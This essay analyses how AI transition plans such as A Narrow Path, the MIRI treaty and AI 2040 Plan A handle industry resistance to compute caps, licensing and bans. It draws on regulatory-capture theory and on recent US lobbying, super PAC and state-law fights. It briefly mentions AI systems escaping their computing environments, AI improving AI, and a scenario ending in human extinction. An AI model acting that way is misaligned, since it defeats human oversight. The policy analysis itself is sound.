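# How published AI transition plans model industry opposition to state restraint

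## The plans and the ways companies influence governments

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, but several companies openly say they intend to, and since 2024 researchers and campaigners have published plans and scenarios for its arrival. Most of these texts rely at some point on state restraint, meaning government action that halts, caps, licenses or takes control of development of the most capable AI systems. Such action would affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and the investors who pay for the training.

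Those firms and investors stand to lose a great deal. A technically sound plan can still fail if it lacks government independence, which is the ability of officials to adopt and enforce a measure that leading AI firms and investors oppose. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in trucking, oil and banking for more than half a century, and their work can be used to test the AI plans.

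### Four recommendations and two forecasts

*A Narrow Path* (October 2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. ControlAI now takes the paper's measures to lawmakers through the campaign set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. These measures include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI, so *A Narrow Path* depends on legislatures to pass these laws and on regulators to enforce them on developers.

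In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while letting less dangerous tools improve. His main instruments are strict liability for harm and compute caps, which are legal limits on the computation used to train or run a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In an example in an appendix, the US executive branch first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The government then introduces licensing, by executive order or through an existing agency.

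*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Both governments would have to want the treaty and then enforce it on their own companies.

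The newest recommendation is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the plan, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training models, but in monitored data centres and under a ceiling that the two governments raise together, the writer Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The sequence starts when a US president chooses to propose the deal.

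The other two texts are mainly forecasts. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to draw the leading companies into a national AI project by about 2027 or 2028. Scher and colleagues class his approach as racing ahead while slowing opponents, so in his account the state takes control of development without meaning to stop it. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research. In one ending a race kills everyone, and in the other the US government pools the leading projects' computing power and brings in outside researchers.

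*AI 2027* lists among its takeaways that secrecy will leave "little oversight over pivotal decisions" by a small group of company leaders and officials. This is a warning about what is likely, so it would be a mistake to read the scenario as a proposal for such a group or to fault it for failing to prevent one. A forecaster who predicts that executives will end up sharing power with officials may well find that outcome appalling.

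A recommendation has the opposite problem, because its writers can simply assume a good government. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that Plan A "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Alexander describes the premise as an America that makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that benefits them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the plan's writers put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

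That defence is partly right, because a low probability doesn't refute a recommendation. But assuming good government is a flaw when the plan depends on it to succeed and does nothing to help bring it about. The two genres also overlap in practice. *Situational Awareness* urges much of what it predicts, and *Plan A* recommends a policy but predicts its effects. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, many readers struggled to tell which parts of *Plan A* were aims and which were included for realism.

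### Four channels of influence

The standard account of how business influences government comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. The result is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

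He reasoned that people study a policy only when they have enough at stake. By his figures, American quotas on oil imports cost the country at least $5 billion a year, and he thought a direct, informed vote would have rejected them. But each driver lost too little to justify spending an evening studying oil policy, while the refiners had every reason to study it. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that more compact groups organise more easily, and frontier developers are a very compact group.

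Lobbying is the most familiar way companies influence governments. In the 1920s trucks began to take freight from the American railways, and the railways responded partly through state limits on truck size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the weight limits of 48 states and found them higher where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, those three factors account for about half of the variation in the limits. The regression is not direct evidence of lobbying, but the Texas rule is hard to explain as a way to protect roads.

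Election spending also influences these officials. A party needs "votes and resources", in Stigler's words, and an industry can supply both. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, they will back "a more complaisant successor", and the threat alone can be enough to secure the favours. The oil quotas survived this way. Nobody could hold a seat on the combined support of everyone who opposed oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards, because those opponents barely noticed the cost, while the beneficiaries were well aware of their gains.

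After a law has passed, companies can still influence regulators through control of expertise and personnel. The legal scholar Richard Posner wrote in 1969 that regulatory commissions are necessarily closely involved in one industry's affairs, which exposes their staff to pressure from that industry (reproduced in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). The prospect of future jobs in the industry adds to this pressure. Stigler observed that economists had denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission's favouritism towards the railways so often that the complaint was a cliché. He thought preaching to the commissioners would change nothing until somebody changed their political support and stopped rewarding them for services to the carriers. AI adds another problem because the regulated firms know things that nobody else does. Aguirre notes that some of them already have the next generation of systems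 in hand.

The fourth channel is structural power, the influence that firms have without lobbying because the state depends on their investment, technology or tax revenue. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a privileged position in market democracies. Companies decide how much to invest and whom to employ, and officials, who cannot order them to do either, must offer inducements. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), he added that when a reform hurts business, lost investment and jobs follow as a punishment that nobody has to organise.

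The financial crisis of 2008 shows how quickly falling markets can put pressure on a government. On 29 September the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue for the banks, and share prices plunged the same day. Four days later the House passed an amended version. Banks also lobbied for the rescue, so the market wasn't the only source of pressure, but it had more effect in one afternoon than lobbyists could have had.

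Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider those costs worth bearing. Lindblom's argument implies that the costs would also make the treaty harder to adopt, because falling share prices could put pressure on officials before the treaty had restrained anything. The state may also come to depend on the firms' models, and Aguirre worries that a handful of giant companies could "effectively take over" governments.

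Stigler allowed exceptions to his rule, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and wrote that not every large industry can get what it wants. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in his article, starting with overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can protect the public and still give large firms an advantage. For example, drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and big companies bear that expense more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit.

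The milder version, in which capture is a strong tendency with exceptions, is more useful for AI because it means the design of a measure matters, as does when officials adopt it. If capture were inevitable, no plan for state restraint could work, and there would be no point in comparing plans.

### Blocking, weakening and redirection

Industry pressure can defeat a plan in three ways. One is blocking, which means preventing or postponing a measure. Stigler found a small example in the licensing of vets, whose customers, livestock farmers, were an unusually well-defined group. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. A few years' delay hardly mattered there, but it could matter a great deal with AI. Scher and colleagues warn that some possible advances would make monitoring unworkable, and a treaty adopted after them would be practically useless.

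Weakening means that a measure passes, but with high thresholds, exemptions or limited enforcement. Compute caps are especially easy to weaken. The MIRI treaty prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while Aguirre's example sets the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Both figures are honest attempts to balance safety against use, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A company that cannot defeat a cap can use that uncertainty to argue for a higher one, and very few voters will notice. The treaty lets governments change its thresholds during negotiations and after it takes effect, which is sensible but also lets companies keep lobbying for higher limits.

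Redirection is the oddest of the three because the state acts forcefully, but officials use powers meant for restraint to favour one firm or group of firms. Federal licensing of road hauliers is an example. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew greatly. *AI 2027* includes a fictional example in its slowdown ending, where the government merges the leading American projects and OpenBrain gets the extra resources.

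Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry by new rivals. Licensing restricts entry, so established frontier developers might welcome it and work to shape it, and the danger is redirection. A low compute cap or an outright ban would stop the leaders along with everyone else, so they are more likely to try to block or weaken it. This is an inference from trucking and airlines, and AI firms may behave differently, but a company's support for regulation in general is weak evidence of how it would respond to a halt.

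### Four questions for each plan

The same four questions apply to all six texts:

1. Does it name industry opposition as an obstacle?
2. What countermeasure does it offer?
3. Who must be independent of the industry, and when?
4. Which step fails first if they are not?

The plans often refer to political will, which may be missing for several reasons. Scher and colleagues write that the will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Aguirre calls political and social will the key missing ingredient. Officials may lack will because they have never heard the argument, because they reject it, because they fear China, or because companies have already influenced them, and each of these calls for a different remedy. Aguirre expects the will to come, if it comes in time, from a widespread realisation of what AI developers are doing. That would help with officials who have never heard the argument,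 but it would do less to move a senator who already understands the danger and expects companies to fund a challenger.

A countermeasure therefore has to change incentives or the channels through which companies influence governments. Examples could include limits on officials' later employment, technical staff whom the companies do not supply, and a voting bloc large enough to outlast the industry's spending. Giving the same officials better arguments is closer to what Stigler called preaching to the commissioners.

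Answering the third question requires specifying who must withstand pressure and when. A legislator has to withstand it on the day of a vote, a president through months of negotiation, and a regulator for as long as the measure lasts. ControlAI proposes independent national AI regulators with authority over frontier developers, but a statute can make an agency independent of ministers without making it independent of the industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, also legally independent, did not allow a single new trunk airline into the American market between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article in 1971.

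The step that fails first is the earliest point in a plan at which an unwilling official could stop or redirect it. In Aguirre's worked example, that could be the opening request from the executive branch. If a plan begins with a statute, the legislature may pass it, and the first failure may come years later, in the office that sets the threshold. For *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the question is whether the better outcomes they describe depend on officials who can refuse the companies.

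## What AI companies and investors have done about regulation since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate committee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. ControlAI's licensing system rests on a similar idea. By June 2026 OpenAI's position had changed. It published a policy blueprint that accepts mandatory government testing of the most capable models but gives the testing agency no power to "approve or block deployments", according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

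OpenAI may have changed its mind about licensing, or licensing may have been easy to endorse when no bill included it. Since 2023, legislators have introduced enough specific bills to show how companies act when a rule might pass.

### Lobbying totals

US law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which issues they raise, but not how much they spend on each issue. Any total for "AI lobbying" therefore depends on which filings are counted. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts the 2025 total at a record $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the large spenders. Those three also lobby on matters such as tax, copyright and children's safety, so the figure is probably closer to the total lobbying spending of companies that lobby on AI than to the amount they spent on AI alone.

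*AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026) cites the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and an increase of 170 percent in three years. This count doesn't distinguish lobbyists who raised AI once from those who worked on nothing else.

The frontier developers' lobbying filings are easier to interpret because these companies sell little besides AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, up from $360,000 and $560,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Both were company records, and both companies set new ones in the second quarter, at $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent far more than either, at $7.1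 million in the first quarter and $5.99 million in the second. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counts about $7.5 million in combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia for July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That implies roughly $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. Both counts show a steep rise, but they must be calculated on different bases, so combining them into one series would be a mistake.

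These sums are small for the companies, so money does not limit their lobbying. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter election-spending law. The filings also cover much more than safety rules. OpenAI's first-quarter topics were copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, while Anthropic's included military procurement, the main issue in its dispute with the Pentagon. A rise in lobbying therefore shows that the companies want more from Washington, but only some of what they want is weaker regulation.

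Tech companies spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2021. Rojas takes the figure from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying. It covers the whole tech industry and every issue it lobbies on, so comparing it with the American $130 million can't show whether Brussels or Washington faces more pressure over AI.

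### Leading the Future and its rivals

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to or coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Other backers included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

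The network copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. It is an organised way to elect what Stigler called a "complaisant successor". Molly White, who writes about tech money in politics, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law, so the spending is largely a message to other candidates.

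Published totals for this money differ widely. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) follows 17 committees, which had raised over $237 million and spent over $54 million by mid-June. White's tracker, which Stan cites, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that super PACs on both sides of the debate also put money into state elections.

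The broader totals all include money from supporters of regulation, so none of them measures opposition alone. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group not use the money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

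The two networks clashed hardest in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first American laws on frontier developers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but if Leading the Future aimed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) note in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

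The network did better in other primaries, usually with much less attention. It spent over $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won a Democratic nomination in Illinois, though cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped her, Common Dreams reported. In Texas, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who also won his nomination. The advertisement praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which draws on Sledge's investigation. Campaign Legal Center complained that this hides the real suppliers, but the Federal Election Commission lacked the quorum it needs to act on complaints.

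By the autumn, candidates had reason to avoid the industry's help. When Sledge wrote in late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The one large exception was the $4.8 million that two super PACs with links to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost on 3 November to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI camp had supported in the closest races also lost. Republicans generally did badly that night, so these defeats don't prove that AI money hurt any candidate, but it clearly wasn't enough for them to win.

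On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stigler's theory helps explain the industry's losses. Industries do best when the public isn't paying attention, and a data centre is a large building that neighbours associate with their electricity bills. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed one in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. A compute cap is less likely to draw this kind of attention because it doesn't affect a particular neighbourhood. The votes did not address whether anyone should train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

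Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million and may well return in 2028. It is still unclear from the elections whether legislators were deterred. If one dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, no spending report would show it.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its later form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That compute threshold is a hundred times higher than the one at which MIRI's treaty would prohibit training. SB 1047 would have allowed training above it, but required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and eventually hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

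OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

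In August 2024, legislators amended California's SB 1047. They removed a proposed state office for frontier models, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. The industry's influence is unusually clear here because Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the amendments answered the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Some of the amendments may also have improved the bill. Anthropic wanted a liability rule instead of a new office because it worried that the office might write bad technical rules.

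The veto is harder to explain, because it fits lobbying, structural power and honest disagreement about equally well. The legislature passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom rejected it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this means he thought the bill was too narrow, which is not what the companies had been saying. But he also opened his case by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor can worry about companies leaving without being lobbied, but OpenAI had also raised that concern with him.

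Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits that was in an earlier draft. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and several trade groups opposed the bill.

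SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions. It has no equivalent of the clause on unreasonable risk in SB 1047, the vetoed bill that could in principle have kept a model off the market. Newsom had a respectable reason for the change, since his own panel of experts had recommended transparency between the two bills, but the result was still a weaker law.

### The RAISE Act in New York

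New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities. Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, which was stronger than California's. It required developers to have safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

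Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and industry groups and investors urged her to reject it. She signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that aligned most of the text with SB 53. The amendments cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's 15 days, and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

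The industry got most of what it wanted from the governor after losing in the legislature, though this doesn't prove that it caused the changes. Two large states have an ordinary reason to keep their rules alike, and by December the White House was threatening states whose AI laws it disliked. Still, it is informative that the bill was weakened after a public vote had gone heavily against the companies, when the governor's office and the sponsors negotiated new terms with no roll call until they had agreed.

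Both states' bills lost the clause that could have stopped a model's release. OpenAI's blueprint also stops short of letting government block releases. The transition plans that depend on licensing or compute caps need a government to have this power, which each text has so far left out.

### Federal preemption

Companies that object to different rules in different states have asked Congress for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal standard to replace them. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea, but Amodei wrote a newspaper article against it.

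On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to strike it, represented Tennessee, where musicians had recently won a law against AI imitations of their voices. The outcome is consistent with Stigler's account of regulation, since much of the pressure that defeated a compact industry came from other well-organised groups protecting their own powers and income, and not from the diffuse public alone.

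By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill they could use to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. The order also directed officials to work out how to withhold broadband money from states with certain AI rules.

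Carrying it out proved difficult. Axios found that agencies missed three deadlines on 11 March 2026, including the one for the list of state laws. The White House published a four-page framework for legislation that month, but it read more like a list of priorities than a bill. Meanwhile, officials called legislators in Republican states about individual AI bills that the officials disliked.

Rojas calls preemption the industry's top legislative priority, so its record is a useful test of claims that AI companies get whatever they want. The companies lost twice in Congress, even though Republicans controlled it and the president was sympathetic. It is also impossible to say how much their pressure contributed to the executive order. Brockman was among Trump's biggest donors, but several of Trump's advisers sincerely believed that state laws would slow the United States in its race with China,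 so they would have needed little lobbying.

A failed attempt at preemption also does the industry little harm. The industry lost one vote by a margin of 98 and tried again within five months. Because preemption has to pass only once, supporters of state laws have to defeat every attempt.

### The federal drafts of mid-2026

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to assess whether the developers' precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

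As released, the text could not force a company to follow an auditor's recommendations. A Trahan staffer told Transformer that the version they planned to introduce would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That would go well beyond SB 53 and restore some of the power that California and New York had removed, but would give it to private auditors.

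AI companies were not the bill's most visible opponents. Several safety groups opposed it because of the preemption clause, and one told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical as well, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer called it the best AI safety bill so far but expected it to stall because of "Washington's dysfunction". A bill can stall without anyone being bribed or threatened, so attributing every such failure to lobbying would badly overestimate its effect.

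OpenAI's blueprint appeared the same week, while Altman was visiting Washington. In it, OpenAI demands that CAISI test models without the power to block them, which would allow a much larger government role than the voluntary arrangements of 2023 but no state restraint.

Trump took a smaller step that week with an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and gave the government early access to some of them. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, led attempts to kill the order. Trump withdrew it at the last minute, but his chief of staff and treasury secretary revived it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposed the order, called the result a "significant loss" for the accelerationist side and thought it prepared the way for licensing. So officials can defeat the industry's closest allies inside an administration, at least over a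 voluntary measure.

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, which changed the balance again (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) says that members of the new Congress want heavy AI regulation, but that the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. He welcomes this as a chance for modest legislation. It is an obstacle for anyone who wants a compute cap, and public opinion has not yet removed it.

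### How far the companies disagree

Anthropic has repeatedly supported rules that other developers resisted, and in June 2026 it argued that it should be possible to slow or pause work on the most capable models, Transformer reported. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see its campaign as an attempt to freeze out competitors, and quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, on how regulation benefits a company by hindering its rivals. Stigler's example of trucking licences illustrates the same danger, that companies will redirect regulation against their competitors.

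The bills don't fit well with the reasonable suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hurt small competitors. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they apply to Anthropic but not to those competitors. The audits in the federal draft similarly fall on frontier developers. A general licensing system would be a better test of the suspicion, because an incumbent could use it against newcomers.

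OpenAI is also split. Employees criticised Brockman's donation as the leadership's attempt to block regulation, and in July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman had already told staff he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, which meant dropping a second $25 million. OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Conway regretted giving at all, according to a representative. Frontier developers depend on a few thousand people who could easily find work elsewhere, and in this case those people influenced a donor more than the Federal Election Commission did.

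These disagreements have limits. Both super PAC networks accept some guardrails, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reproduces, and their sharpest differences concern preemption. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind jointly asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, a rule that would apply mainly to another industry. The companies disagree about transparency, audits and the role of the states. Of these positions, Anthropic's support for having the option of a pause goes furthest towards state restraint. Anthropic voiced it in the same week that it filed to sell shares to the public.

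A plan could still make use of the divisions. A company that has publicly endorsed a pause option would find it awkward to fight a bill that created one, and a rival can fund the other side of an argument, as happened in New York. But an alliance that stays united on disclosure rules may split over a cap that stops every member from training its next model.

### What governments depend on

Structural power is harder to document than lobbying, and share prices are the easiest part of it to observe. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI training, lost nearly $600 billion in market value because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model. A credible announcement that the United States and China were about to cap training would presumably frighten investors more than a competitor did, and Nvidia has since become the world's most valuable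 company.

More people are gaining a stake in AI companies' share prices. Transformer reported in June that Anthropic, valued at $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was seeking $75 billion from its own share sale. Once such companies enter the main stock indices, pension funds will hold their shares more or less automatically. A cap would then cost ordinary savers money, including many who tell pollsters they want AI regulated. Even before SpaceX's sale, ten members of the Trump administration may have held up to $43.8 million of SpaceX or xAI stock.

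Economic growth gives officials another reason for caution. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He warned that this didn't mean the economy would have stood still without the AI boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other investment higher. Much of the equipment was also imported. Even with those qualifications, a president facing re-election might still worry about the economic effects of restraining AI.

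Construction work creates the same pressure locally. Labour unions helped to defeat bills restricting data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, according to Transformer. They wanted the building jobs and did not need AI companies to persuade them. This is close to what Lindblom described, except that the punishment in his account requires no organisation, and here the unions provided some.

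Military and intelligence agencies depend on the AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By June 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, possibly with company staff working inside the agency. An agency that relies on one model will want its successor, and it can argue against a cap from inside the government, in classified meetings that lobbying disclosures don't cover.

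France resisted regulation with much less at stake. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister. The hope that Mistral would become a national champion was enough to motivate France, even though the company was only a few months old and contributed almost nothing to French growth. The final law kept binding rules despite the three governments' opposition, with extra duties for models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

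No government has yet tried to impose a compute cap and retreated when markets fell, so the effect of structural power on state restraint remains an inference from these smaller cases. The effect could become stronger if the state owned shares in AI companies. Senior US officials have discussed taking government stakes in the leading ones, and Altman has reportedly suggested that OpenAI could hand over shares voluntarily. As a shareholder, the state would have more say in what OpenAI does, but it would also lose money if it told OpenAI to stop.

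## A Narrow Path: licensing, a regulator and direct persuasion of lawmakers

The licensing system in *A Narrow Path* works only if a regulator can refuse a licence, a power that California and New York dropped from their bills. In 2025 ControlAI added the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to win the necessary votes from lawmakers.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI divides the plan into three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that should hold for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international bodies so that the national rules survive competition between countries. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict what an AI system can do, so that people can build powerful AI and keep control of it.

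Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the choice of 20 years in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that governments are slow, and that choosing a definite number forced the writers to check whether their measures would last that long. He doesn't want to stop all AI development during those years, and he expects weaker systems to automate most labour, so AI companies would still have plenty to sell.

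Phase 0 prohibits anyone from building superintelligence, and prohibits AI systems from improving other AI systems or breaking out of the computing environment where their developers run them. It also prohibits "unbounded" AI, meaning a system whose developer can't show in advance which dangerous things it will be unable to do. AlphaFold passes this test easily because it only predicts the structure of proteins. A general chatbot would need a safety case, which is a robust argument that it won't use the capabilities that worry the regulator.

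The rule against AI improving AI applies only to "found systems", ControlAI's term for programs, including large language models, that developers grow through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Miotti would forbid GPT-4 from helping considerably to develop GPT-5, but Nvidia could still use AI to design chips. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their engineers' work. The companies will probably fight this rule at least as hard as a ban on superintelligence, because it would disrupt their daily business, whereas the ban would take away a product they don't have yet.

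ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief for American legislators, sets out the licensing system. Developers need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and must explain how they would shut it down. Cloud providers and data centres need a compute licence if they operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and they must track their hardware and identify their customers. A company that wants to build a product on a licensed model needs an application licence, for which it declares the product's purpose and sector.

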